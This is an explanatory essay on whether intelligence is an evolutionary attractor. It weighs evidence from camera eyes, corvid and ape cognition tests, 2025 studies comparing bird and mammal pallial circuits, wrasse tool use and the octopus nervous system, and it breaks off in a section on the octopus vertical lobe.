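# What the repeated evolution of intelligence shows about how general minds arise

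## What convergent evolution is and what it could show about intelligence

Convergent evolution is the independent origin of a similar trait in separate lineages. Wings arose separately in birds, bats and insects. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, both descend from land animals and independently evolved flippers and tail fins. The ability to solve unfamiliar problems flexibly also appears to have evolved separately in crows, apes, octopuses and some other animals, but human-level intelligence, the kind that produces science and machinery, has evolved only once.

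If intelligence evolved several times, it may be an attractor, an outcome that a search process such as evolution tends to reach from many different starting points. Or a few lineages may have been lucky, perhaps because they all inherited the same unusual features that made intelligence easier to evolve. Which explanation is right affects how common we should expect minds to be on other planets. It also affects what we should expect of artificial neural networks, which acquire their abilities through training, a different search process.

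Two species can share a trait because each lineage evolved it independently, because both inherited it from a common ancestor, or because both inherited its components and combined them separately. Counting intelligent species doesn't show which explanation applies. Eyes are the standard example for distinguishing these explanations.

### What two kinds of camera eye share

Vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells called the retina. Their last common ancestor had no image-forming eye, according to *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*. Differences in anatomy are consistent with the two eyes having evolved separately. Light in a squid's eye falls directly on the photoreceptors, whereas light in a vertebrate's eye first crosses several layers of other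 cells, some of which process the signal before it goes to the brain. The photoreceptors also differ in structure. Invertebrate photoreceptors bear tiny projections, while vertebrate ones contain stacks of discs, according to *Transcriptome Analysis of Nautilus and Pygmy Squid Developing Eye*.

The genetics complicates this picture. Both eyes detect light with opsins, a family of proteins, and develop with the help of PAX6, a gene that controls the activity of other genes. Vertebrates and cephalopods inherited opsins and PAX6 from a common ancestor, and biologists call this kind of similarity homology. In the 1990s geneticists discovered, to their surprise, that mutations in versions of PAX6 cause similar eye defects in fruit flies, mice and humans. *The new biology* recounts that a much-cited 1977 survey had concluded that photoreceptors evolved 40 to 65 times, more or less from scratch.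 The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr had called the search for homologous genes "quite futile" except in very close relatives, and *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, 2025) quotes his verdict as typical of its time.

Yet two organs can use the same gene without having evolved from the same ancestral organ. According to *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits*, PAX6 is older than eyes, and insects and vertebrates recruited it separately. The paper also describes Distal-less, a gene that helps form butterfly eyespots, the limbs of four-limbed vertebrates, and the tube feet of starfish and their relatives, although these structures do not derive from one inherited organ. Deep homology is the term for old machinery shared by structures that evolved separately.

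The camera eye as a whole is convergent, but some of its parts are homologous. Biologists speak of parallel evolution when separate lineages build a similar trait from the same inherited starting materials, and eyes are arguably partly parallel. *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye* places the origin of most of the genes for eye development before the split between cnidarians (jellyfish, corals and their relatives) and bilaterians (animals with a left and a right side). The lineages that later evolved good eyes therefore inherited many of these genes.

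### Degrees of independence

Independence is a matter of degree, and the repeated evolution seen in stickleback fish is only weakly independent. Populations in isolated glacial lakes have repeatedly reduced their pelvic armour through mutations that switch off the same inherited gene, Pitx1. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, use the case to show how little a repeat may prove. The loss is predictable in sticklebacks, but it is almost no help in predicting how an animal with a different developmental system will evolve. The pattern is not limited to sticklebacks. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, points to a survey of animals, plants and yeasts in which similar traits in different groups often came from separate mutations in the same genes.

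The reasoning is easier to see as arithmetic. Suppose a trait T can evolve only where some inherited component C is already present. Over many imagined histories of life, the chance of the trait is then

P(T) = P(C) × P(T given C).

Twenty origins of T among the descendants of one animal that had C are good evidence that P(T given C) is high. They are not evidence about P(C), because all twenty depend on a single appearance of C. If T evolved in two lineages that split before C existed, either C arose twice or T did not need C. Repeated evolution is therefore stronger evidence when the lineages split earlier and share fewer biological mechanisms.

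Where nobody has traced the developmental machinery directly, Powell and Mariscal accept evolutionary distance as a tentative proxy for independence. For some of the animals that come up most often in debates about intelligence, the distances from humans are roughly these:

| Animals | Approximate time since the split from the human lineage | Relevant inheritance in common with humans |
|---|---|---|
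| Elephants | 100 million years | A mammalian brain, with a neocortex |
| Birds | 320 million years | A vertebrate brain, with a pallium |
| Octopuses | 600 million years | Nerve cells, opsins, PAX6 |
| Bees | 600 million years | Nerve cells, opsins, PAX6 |

These figures are rounded, and estimates of the oldest split vary by tens of millions of years. Octopuses and bees have the same date because they belong to the same branch, which split from the lineage leading to vertebrates. They split from each other somewhat later, more than 500 million years ago. The pallium is the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain and includes the neocortex in mammals. Researchers still debate how much of its circuitry birds and mammals inherited from their common ancestor.

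An octopus is therefore a more independent comparison for an ape than a crow is, but not a fully independent one. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, count vertebrates, molluscs and arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans) as separate origins of complex cognition. They accept that all three groups used cell types and developmental mechanisms that the ancestor of the bilaterians probably had. They think the increase in neuron numbers and much of how the neurons are organised evolved convergently.

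### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's reply

The question about intelligence is one case of an older debate about how differently the history of life could have gone. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould took up that debate in *Wonderful Life* (1989), his book about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of Cambrian fossils a little over 500 million years old. He imagined rewinding the tape of life to the Cambrian, erasing everything that followed, and letting it run again, and he held that the result would look radically different. Many Cambrian animals died out, and he thought a biologist could not have picked the survivors from their anatomy or ecological prominence. If the human mind depended on one particular set of survivors, he wrote, we "would probably never arise again", even in a thousand replays. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) calls this sensitivity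 of outcomes to the details of history "historical contingency".

Gould granted that physical law constrains the general form of organisms, and he would probably have accepted that fast swimmers on any planet will be streamlined. His claim was about finer detail, such as which body plans exist at all. Critics have often misread him as denying that evolution repeats itself.

Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist who also became known for his work on the Burgess fossils (Natural History magazine), came to the opposite view. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that constraints leave very few workable solutions, so lineages keep arriving at the same ones. For example, the proteins insects use to smell cross the cell membrane seven times, as opsins do, but the two families evolved separately. Some steps, such as the origin of nervous systems, seem to have happened only once,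 but he points to components that already existed. Sponges have no nervous tissue, but they have many of the proteins that nerve cells use to receive signals from one another. He concludes that "something very like a human is an evolutionary inevitability".

The insect proteins are the better evidence. The presence of the parts is weaker evidence than their repeated assembly, and living sponges have all those proteins but no nerve cells. The 2010 article refers readers to an earlier book for the argument about humans and mentions crows only in passing.

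Conway Morris also responds to a laboratory result that seems to support Gould. Richard Lenski's group has kept twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, identical at the start, for tens of thousands of generations. After more than 30,000 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, a chemical in its growth medium, and the change depended on chance mutations earlier in that population's history. Conway Morris accepts that the change was contingent but calls this "of only parochial relevance", since most other microbes can use citrate, and so can some wild *E. coli*, thanks to genes on plasmids (small, separate pieces of DNA). This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks citrate use itself is a fluke. But bacteria pass plasmids to one another, so citrate use could be widespread without having evolved independently many times.

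### Which repeats are evidence of general laws

Russell Powell, a philosopher at Boston University, has tried to separate the repeats that bear on this dispute from those that do not. In their paper, he and Mariscal call an outcome radically contingent if it depends on events that would be missing from the vast majority of alternative histories. They call a repeat "Gouldian" when selection produced it by working on an inherited developmental system that could easily have been different. They count the remaining repeats as true convergence. Flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, and ant mimicry has evolved more than 70 times in insects and spiders. Those tallies are weak evidence because they presuppose beetles or ants, and a replay of evolution might produce neither.

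Powell and Mariscal judge a case of repeated evolution by its specificity, independence and scope. Specificity is how much detail the description of the recurring trait contains. "Blubber", for example, is more specific than "insulation". Gould had already conceded that vaguely described outcomes are likely to recur, so only fairly specific ones count as evidence against him. They judge independence by whether the machinery that the lineages share causes the resemblance. Scope is how widespread the conditions necessary for the outcome are. An outcome that needs only light and water has a wider scope than one that needs beetles, since light and water are common in the universe and beetles, as far as anyone knows, are not.

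Camera eyes do well on each count. Their structure is specific, and light is everywhere. Experiments that manipulate the PAX6 gene indicate that it triggers eye development but is not responsible for the particular features that make two camera eyes alike, so a shared PAX6 does not make the eye a Gouldian repeat. Powell and Mariscal still do not call the case decisive. Light-sensing cells may have originated only once, and if that was a fluke, complex eyes are a likely outcome only for life that already has such cells. Any claim that an outcome is robust is relative to some starting point.

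Most lineages with simple eyespots, some 70 of them, never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. Such failures weaken the case for convergence less than they seem to, because a trait can be improbable for any one lineage but almost certain to evolve somewhere on a planet. If each of 500 independent lineages has a 1 per cent chance of evolving a trait, the chance that at least one does is above 99 per cent. Gould's thesis was that some outcomes would never appear in thousands of replays of evolution, and a handful of true convergences counts against that even if most lineages never evolved the trait.

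### Three levels of intelligence

Applying this test to intelligence requires defining what recurs, and there is no agreed definition. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, adopt one from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had collected some 71 definitions and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is broad enough to cover both bees and software, but that breadth also makes it unspecific. People who study animals usually mean something narrower. *Arthropod Intelligence?*, a paper on the spider *Portia*, is about flexible problem-solving, which it places on a continuum from skills tied to one domain to skills that work in many. Distinguishing three levels avoids much confusion.

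Flexible learning is the least demanding. Mikhalevich and colleagues call behaviour flexible when, throughout an animal's life, experience can change the rules that govern it. A male fruit fly that runs through a fixed courtship routine whenever it detects a receptive female responds to its surroundings, but its behaviour is not flexible in this sense.

Problem-solving across domains is a stricter standard. It corresponds to general intelligence, the ability to solve many kinds of problem, including new ones, with the same mental resources. An animal with several separate specialised abilities could look just as versatile, so some researchers look for a g factor, a statistical factor that summarises how far individuals who do well on one mental test also do well on others.

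Technological intelligence is the capacity to develop things like metallurgy, telescopes and computers. It depends on cumulative culture, knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Humans are the only known case, so there is no second origin to assess. The repeated evolution of flexible learning does not count as repeated evolution of technological intelligence. The human case is also subject to an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

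The conditions that favour complex cognition seem widespread, at least among mobile animals with nervous systems. Mikhalevich and colleagues propose a model in which complex cognition is favoured where useful cues are plentiful and vary over time and place, as they do for a predator whose prey keeps changing. It tends not to evolve where useful cues are few, where camouflage or a simple rule of thumb meets the same need with fewer resources, or where the lineage lacks the nervous system to build on. If so, flexible learning could evolve fairly widely once animals exist.

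Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubt that intelligence is a single thing on which lineages could converge. They accept that chordates (the group that includes vertebrates), cephalopods and arthropods independently evolved complex brains along with complex movement, and that behaviour has converged, but they expect the mechanisms to differ with the bodies they control. They also suspect that "intelligence" is defined by a human standard, since researchers ask whether crows are feathered apes but never whether apes are wingless crows. Their argument seems right as a warning against inferring a similar mind from a similar test result. It is a weaker objection to the idea of an attractor, because if very different nervous systems produce the same flexible behaviour, that behaviour does not depend on one particular kind of brain happening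 to evolve. Powell and Mariscal argue more generally that a function many structures can perform may be robust even where the structures are not.

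## Crows, parrots and apes

The last common ancestor of crows and apes was a lizard-like animal whose living descendants also include turtles, lizards and chickens. Ravens plan ahead, crows use tools, and cockatoos break into booby-trapped rubbish bins, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*. Few of that ancestor's other descendants do anything comparable, so apes probably became clever separately from parrots and corvids (crows, ravens, jays and jackdaws). The strength of this evidence for an attractor depends on whether the birds match apes, and on how much of the relevant brain circuitry both groups inherited from that ancestor.

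### Birds and apes on the same tests

Psychologists long thought that only humans and perhaps apes could plan ahead. In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) tested five bonobos and five orangutans. More often than chance would predict, the apes chose a suitable tool, carried it away and brought it back to use an hour later, or 14 hours later in some trials.

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tested whether five hand-raised ravens could plan ahead. The birds first learned to open a box with a stone. Later the experimenters showed them the box when they had no stone, then took the box away. An hour after that, in a different place, each raven could choose one object from a tray that held the stone and several useless items. The experimenters brought the box back 15 minutes later. The ravens took the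 stone in roughly four out of five trials. They did about as well when the useful object was a token they could later exchange for food, and they still chose well when the delay was 17 hours. Ravens don't habitually use tools in the wild and they don't barter, so an inherited specialisation like the one they have for hiding food is unlikely to explain the result.

Critics doubt that this was planning. Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf (2017), in *Flexible Planning in Ravens?*, pointed out that the birds had already learned to associate the stone with food, so they may have picked it because they had come to value it. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated an animal that learned by association and had no model of the future. Actions gained value if they had led to food, and objects gained value if they had come before a rewarded action. The simulation reproduced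 the main pattern of results for both ravens and apes. If Lind is right, these experiments don't demonstrate planning in either group, though the two groups' results are still similar.

Pika and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, tested a wider range of skills. They adapted the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which other researchers had already given to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, so that birds could respond with their beaks. Eight hand-raised ravens took the tests at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months old. At four months they already scored about as well as adult apes on quantities, causality, social learning, communication and judging what others know or intend. Their scores changed little after that. They did worse than the apes on spatial tasks.

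Eight birds raised by people are a thin basis for a claim about a species, and parrots did badly on the same battery. When Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2019) gave it to three species of macaw and to African grey parrots, in *Primate cognition test battery in parrots*, the birds performed at chance on most tasks. Parrots solve hard problems in other settings, so the battery may suit some species better than others. (Whether scores on such a battery reflect one general ability, a g factor, is a further question.)

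The evidence on self-control has the same weakness. *The evolution of self-control* (MacLean et al., 2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. In the other task, the animal repeatedly finds food in one container, then watches a person move the food to another, and has to resist going back to the first. Great apes did best, and absolute brain size was the best predictor of a species' score.

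Few of those species were birds. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) then gave the cylinder task to three corvid species in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation despite smaller brains*. Ravens were correct on every trial, jackdaws on 97 per cent and New Caledonian crows on 92 per cent. These scores were indistinguishable from those of great apes, but the task can't measure differences in ability above the level needed for a perfect score.

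In *Does absolute brain size really predict self-control?*, Jelbert, Taylor and Gray (2016) found a problem with the other task, A-not-B. New Caledonian crows were more likely to pass it after training to follow food in a person's moving hand, and they improved more than crows trained on an unrelated task that also required restraint. Some animals in the 36-species study may therefore have failed because they lost track of the hand. Parrots do markedly worse than crows on the cylinder task but improve quickly with practice, which suggests that this task also measures something besides self-control.

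I would put more weight on the range of tasks corvids pass than on any single score. Ravens and crows do about as well as great apes on these tasks, but direct comparisons are less favourable to parrots.

### The same circuit in two kinds of brain

For much of the twentieth century, anatomists inferred that bird behaviour was largely reflexive because birds have no neocortex. Researchers believed that this part of the mammalian brain, a sheet of neurons in six layers, was responsible for reasoning. Most of the bird pallium consists of clusters of neurons without obvious layers.

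Harvey Karten, a neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to overturn this view in the 1960s by tracing connections in the brains of pigeons and other birds. He concentrated on the dorsal ventricular ridge, a large mass of neurons that makes up most of the bird pallium. Its wiring resembled that of the neocortex. In both, one group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station for the senses. These neurons pass the signals to a second group, which integrates them, and a third group sends the output to other parts of the brain. Birds have another circuit of this kind in the hyperpallium, a region near the top of the forebrain. Anatomists match the parts roughly as follows:

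| Role | Mammalian neocortex | Dorsal ventricular ridge | Hyperpallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives input from the thalamus | Layer 4 | Entopallium | Intercalated part |
| Integrates | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium | Intermediate and densocellular parts |
| Sends output | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium | Apical part |

The table leaves out that some neurons in the deep layers of the neocortex also integrate, and that a neighbouring region in birds, the mesopallium, does much of the integrating for the dorsal ventricular ridge. Karten concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor. On this view, evolution rearranged the same neurons into layers in mammals and clusters in birds.

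Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, reached the opposite conclusion a few decades later by comparing embryos. The neocortex grows from the dorsal zone of the embryonic pallium, whereas the dorsal ventricular ridge grows from lower zones, which in mammals produce mainly the amygdala and the part of the cortex that processes smell. If structures that grow from different zones are different structures, the similar wiring must have evolved twice.

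The dispute is more about the components of intelligence than about intelligence itself. Even if Karten was right, the common ancestor had only a basic sensory circuit, which corvids and apes expanded independently, so their intelligence would be an example of parallel evolution. If Puelles was right, the circuit itself evolved convergently, so evolving intelligence again would depend less on one ancestor happening to have it.

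### When and where the neurons form

Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 brought the two approaches together. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues asked whether the circuit develops the same way in chicks, mice and geckos. (Amniotes are mammals, birds and reptiles.) They injected embryos with a label that cells take up when they copy their DNA. Neurons that formed around the time of injection kept the label, so the team could later see where those neurons had settled. They injected chick embryos on day 4, 6 or 8 of incubation, and most comparisons used five to nine animals.

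In the mouse cortex, the output neurons of the deep layers form first, then the receiving neurons of layer 4, and finally the integrating neurons of layers 2 and 3. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, the receiving neurons form first, and the last neurons to form at the level of the visual circuit don't join that circuit. In the chick's hyperpallium, neurons that formed on day 6 and on day 8 settled in all three parts, so the time when a neuron formed didn't predict its role.

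The hyperpallium result matters because the hyperpallium grows from the dorsal zone, as the neocortex does. It is therefore the bird circuit we would most expect to develop like the mammalian one.

In geckos, the dorsal ventricular ridge forms receiving neurons first, as in chicks, but the dorsal cortex, a simple layered structure, forms output neurons first, as in mice. One explanation is that the common ancestor's dorsal cortex also formed output neurons first and that birds later lost this order. The team had only eight gecko embryos, too few to run statistical tests.

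The researchers then compared which genes were active in early-forming neurons, using 3,123 neurons from chicks and 3,634 from mice. The species differed much more in their excitatory neurons, which use the neurotransmitter glutamate to carry signals through the circuit, than in their inhibitory neurons, which use GABA to restrain or adjust that activity. When the team pooled the cells and sorted them by gene activity, four of the six excitatory groups came almost entirely from one species, while all four inhibitory groups contained both chick and mouse cells.

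A mathematical model offered some support for convergence. The team simulated randomly wired networks that grew on the schedules measured in mice and chicks, and both developed similar spontaneous activity. When the team shuffled the order in which regions formed, the real orders still gave the highest value of a measure that rises as the wiring becomes more random. This is suggestive at best, since the model starts from random connections and doesn't perform any sensory task.

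Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge that their central inference depends on the assumption that an inherited circuit should still develop in an inherited way. Biologists know of exceptions. Salamanders form their digits in a different order from other four-limbed animals, yet most biologists still treat the digits as inherited from a common ancestor. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues respond that brain circuits seem to be more conservative. The circuitry of the cerebellum, for example, develops in the same sequence in all the amniotes that members of their group examined, and they know of no accepted case of a shared brain circuit whose development differs so much.

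They also note that nobody has described a circuit like this in amphibians, and that a report of one in fish has not held up. I find this less persuasive, because an ancestor of the amniotes could have evolved the circuit after its lineage split from amphibians and passed it on to both birds and mammals.

*Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025), the University of the Basque Country's press statement on this study and its companion, presents the independent origin as established. But according to the paper itself, the study's methods can't definitively rule out an inherited circuit, though convergence is the simpler explanation.

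### Which cells and genetic switches are shared

The companion study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025), surveyed the whole chicken pallium. Its 2024 preprint classified 91,829 cells from adults and 142,429 from embryos at eight stages, then compared them with cells from mice and lizards. Because the study included adults, it could check whether the differences seen in early-forming neurons last into adulthood.

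Zaremba and colleagues found mouse counterparts for nearly all the chicken's types of inhibitory neuron. Their arrangement has changed, though, and one type confined to a small part of the amygdala in mammals is abundant across the entire bird pallium. Excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, are also similar in chickens, lizards and mice. So is one excitatory type in the claustrum, a thin structure beneath the mammalian cortex. Elsewhere the excitatory neurons have diverged, and the receiving neurons of the dorsal ventricular ridge look more like mouse neurons that process smell than like those of layer 4.

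The same study concludes, however, that the receiving neurons of the hyperpallium probably share an origin with neurons in layers 4 and 5 of the neocortex. The case for independent evolution is therefore strongest for the dorsal ventricular ridge, the larger of the two bird circuits.

The atlas also shows convergence within a single brain. Neurons in the hyperpallium and the nidopallium come from separate lineages in the embryo and still differ shortly before hatching. In the adult, several types are practically indistinguishable between the two regions in the genes they use and in which stretches of their DNA are accessible. Earlier tracing studies found no sign that cells move from one region to the other. The team suspects that the surge of sensory input after hatching completes the convergence.

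That finding weakens arguments for Karten's view that rely on adult anatomy, since it shows that neurons with different origins can become nearly identical when they do similar jobs.

*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025) examines the DNA that controls which genes a cell uses. Proteins switch genes on by binding to stretches of DNA called enhancers, and each type of cell relies on a characteristic combination of binding sites. The team trained five neural networks, two on mouse data, two on human data and one on chicken data, to identify a cell's type from the DNA sequences accessible in that type of cell. Then they gave the mammalian networks chicken DNA. If the networks could still identify the right cell type, birds and mammals must control that type with similar combinations of sites.

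For inhibitory neurons and for cells other than neurons, the match was close to one-to-one. For example, the gene FOXP2 has a possible enhancer that is about 95 per cent identical in mouse and chicken. Hecker and colleagues attached each version to a gene for a fluorescent protein and injected it into mouse brains. The protein appeared mainly in the striatum, where the networks had predicted the enhancer would work.

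Excitatory neurons matched less neatly, with several types in one species resembling several in the other. Neurons in the bird mesopallium were most like those in the deep layers of the neocortex, while those in the hyperpallium and nidopallium were most like those in the upper layers. All three papers found some version of the link between the mesopallium and deep cortical neurons, which makes it the best candidate for an inherited excitatory type outside the hippocampus and claustrum. The link was unexpected because the two groups of neurons connect to different places.

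Shared enhancer patterns show that birds and mammals evolved with many of the same genetic tools. They don't prove that a cell type was inherited from a common ancestor, just as a shared PAX6 gene doesn't prove that eyes were.

Specialists still disagree about whether Puelles or Karten was right. Maria Tosches, who studies brain evolution at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün of Ruhr University Bochum, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the results were closer to Karten's ideas. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the study of chicks, mice and geckos, said that both were right. Suzuki and Hirata (2014) had made an earlier case for inheritance in *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*. Based on chickens and turtles, they proposed that the common ancestor already had several of the neuron types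 now found in separate cortical layers. The number of zones in the embryonic pallium also remains in dispute, according to *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*.

I think birds and mammals inherited their inhibitory neurons and many genetic switches from a common ancestor, but that the order of development and most of the excitatory neurons in the birds' dorsal ventricular ridge evolved independently. If so, bird and mammal intelligence is more convergent than Karten thought, though still partly a result of parallel evolution.

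None of the three papers examined crows or parrots, and the only apes included were humans, in the enhancer study. All three used chickens for birds and mainly mice for mammals, so their findings apply to the sensory circuits of birds and mammals generally, which evolved before the differences between ravens and chickens.

### Small brains with many neurons

Part of that difference is the number of neurons. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted them in 28 bird species. Their method was to break brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei, stain the ones that came from neurons, and count a sample. Parrots and songbirds, the group that includes corvids, turned out to have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Some approximate figures, with earlier counts for primates:

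| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the pallium (cortex in primates) |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 1.9 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 1.1 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 1.7 billion |
| Human | 1,500 g | 16 billion |

A raven has about as many pallial neurons as a capuchin, in a brain roughly a quarter of the mass. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (Estienne, Simion and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways that animals evolved large numbers of neurons in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, which contains the pallium. Mammals expanded the surface of the cortex, and birds packed neurons more densely into the pallium.

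These counts explain how small brains can be capable, but they don't explain all the test results. Chimpanzees have something like six or seven billion cortical neurons, several times as many as ravens. Either the two are equally capable and neuron count isn't all that matters, or the tests don't measure what the extra neurons do. After the corvid results came out, a new analysis suggested that the number of pallial neurons predicts scores on the cylinder task better than brain size does. But when Kabadayi and colleagues tested four parrot species in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* (2017), the birds scored well below the corvids, even though many parrots have plenty of pallial neurons.

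Parrots also add less independent evidence than their abilities might suggest. They are closely related to songbirds, and both groups may have inherited their densely packed neurons from a shared ancestor.

### Four features that recur

Güntürkün has tried to say what clever birds and mammals have in common beyond sheer numbers. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024), in *Why birds are smart*, list four features:

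- a large number of neurons in the associative parts of the pallium, which combine information instead of handling a single sense or movement
- an area that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and control
- a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical signal important in learning and motivation, to the associative areas
- patterns of neural activity that can hold information in working memory for a short time

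The prefrontal-like area in birds is the best example of convergence. It lies in the nidopallium, at the back of the forebrain, whereas the prefrontal cortex of mammals is at the front. Yet the two areas have similar connections to sensory and motor areas, a similar supply of dopamine, and neurons that stay active while an animal keeps something in mind.

Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose suggest that the four features may be necessary for complex cognition, and also call them "hard to replace". The evidence seems to fit the second description better. One counterexample is enough to show that a feature is unnecessary, as birds do for the six-layered neocortex. Showing that a feature is necessary is much harder, because two lineages that share it may simply have started from similar material. For example, dopamine neurons that project to the forebrain are older than the split between birds and mammals,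 so it is not very surprising that both lineages used them.

Researchers who compare only clever animals will find many shared features, including some that have nothing to do with intelligence, so it helps to look at less clever relatives too. Pigeons also have the prefrontal-like area and its dopamine supply, and much of what researchers know about the area comes from pigeons. Having this area therefore can't be what sets crows apart from pigeons, although crows may still need it. Crows and pigeons do differ in their number of associative neurons, so that number is a better candidate for explaining why some birds are cleverer than others.

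A stronger test would be to study an animal outside the amniotes whose behavior is comparably flexible. If it had the same features, that would strengthen the case that they are necessary, and any it lacked would have to come off the list.

### Fish that use anvils

Wrasses, a family of reef fish, come close to offering such a test. Several species carry shellfish in their jaws to a suitable rock or coral and smash them open with repeated blows. The behaviour does not seem entirely fixed, since in aquariums some individuals of one species use a hard surface to break up food pellets too large to swallow.

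Estienne and colleagues compared the brains of three wrasse species with those of other bony fish, 11 species in all. Two of the wrasses use anvils and the third, a cleaner wrasse, is known for its complex social behaviour. The anvil users had the largest brains for their body size in the sample. One of them, *Choerodon anchorago*, had on average more brain cells than a hamster of about twice its weight.

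The telencephalon made up 24 per cent of brain mass in wrasses and 15 per cent in the other fish. In a crow or an ape, that extra mass would come with a larger share of the brain's cells, but the share in the wrasse telencephalon was not significantly higher. Three-dimensional imaging pointed instead to thick bundles of fibres in wrasses that connect the pallium to the inferior lobe, a structure on the underside of the fish brain that birds and mammals don't have. The bundles were smaller in cichlids, a family of fish with elaborate parental care and nest building, and the imaging could not detect them in trout, zebrafish or the Mexican tetra.

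Even in *Choerodon anchorago*, the telencephalon makes up only about 28 per cent of the brain, compared with about 80 per cent in tool-using primates, parrots and corvids. The inferior lobe receives information about taste and vision, and probably touch and hearing in some species, and it sends signals towards the cerebellum, which helps control movement. A fish has to manipulate objects with its mouth, so the lobe might do some of what a motor cortex does. It might instead take part in something closer to executive control. Estienne and colleagues conclude that mammals, birds and bony fish may have evolved at least three different ways of organising a brain capable of higher-order cognition.

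If so, a greatly enlarged pallium is not the only way for a vertebrate to become a flexible tool user. But the study was anatomical and did not test whether the inferior lobe is needed for using an anvil. It also did not count neurons separately from other brain cells, and most of its specimens were small. Wrasses have also been tested on a much narrower range of tasks than ravens, and Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that the fish's anvil use could be a fairly stereotyped routine that needs little executive control.

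## Octopuses, cuttlefish and bees

Crows and apes both inherited a vertebrate brain with a pallium, but octopuses, cuttlefish and bees did not. Nobody has identified a fossil of their last common ancestor with vertebrates, but biologists usually reconstruct the animal as small and wormlike, with at most a simple nervous system.

Invertebrates are a more independent test than birds, but harder to study. An octopus tends to tamper with any equipment attached to it, and tasks designed for land vertebrates work poorly for an animal with eight boneless arms.

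### The octopus nervous system

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than any other invertebrate and about as many as a ferret has in its brain, according to Elagoz, Van Dijck and colleagues (2024), in *Embryonic development of a centralised brain in coleoid cephalopods*. (Coleoids are the soft-bodied cephalopods: octopuses, squid and cuttlefish.)

Most of an octopus's neurons are outside its head, so the comparison with the ferret is a little misleading. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* puts roughly 330 million of them in the peripheral nervous system. A nerve cord runs down each arm, and *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* describes a local cluster of neurons at the base of every sucker that handles sensation and controls nearby muscle. An amputated arm can still make movements much like those of an intact one.

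Many of the remaining neurons are in the two optic lobes, which process vision. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* reports that the brain has 45 to 50 million neurons without these lobes. A raven has around 25 times as many in its pallium alone. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the octopus's brain, optic lobes and arms, according to the same paper. The brain selects and starts an action, while circuits in the arms determine much of the movement.

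The brain gains most of its neurons after hatching. Elagoz and colleagues give estimates of 200,000 neurons in a hatchling's brain and 200 million in an adult's, including the optic lobes. In the embryo, the genes that turn dividing cells into neurons switch on in an order shared by most animals with a left and a right side. Young neurons then migrate long distances into the brain, as they do in vertebrates. The large brain of cephalopods is therefore new, but it develops partly through an inherited process.

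### How the vertical lobe stores memories

The octopus's vertical lobe, at the top of the brain, is central to learning and memory. It holds about 25 million neurons, roughly half the brain's total excluding the optic lobes. Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023) mapped part of its wiring in *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*. They cut a tiny piece of the lobe into 892 slices, photographed each with an electron microscope and traced 516 nerve-cell processes through the stack.

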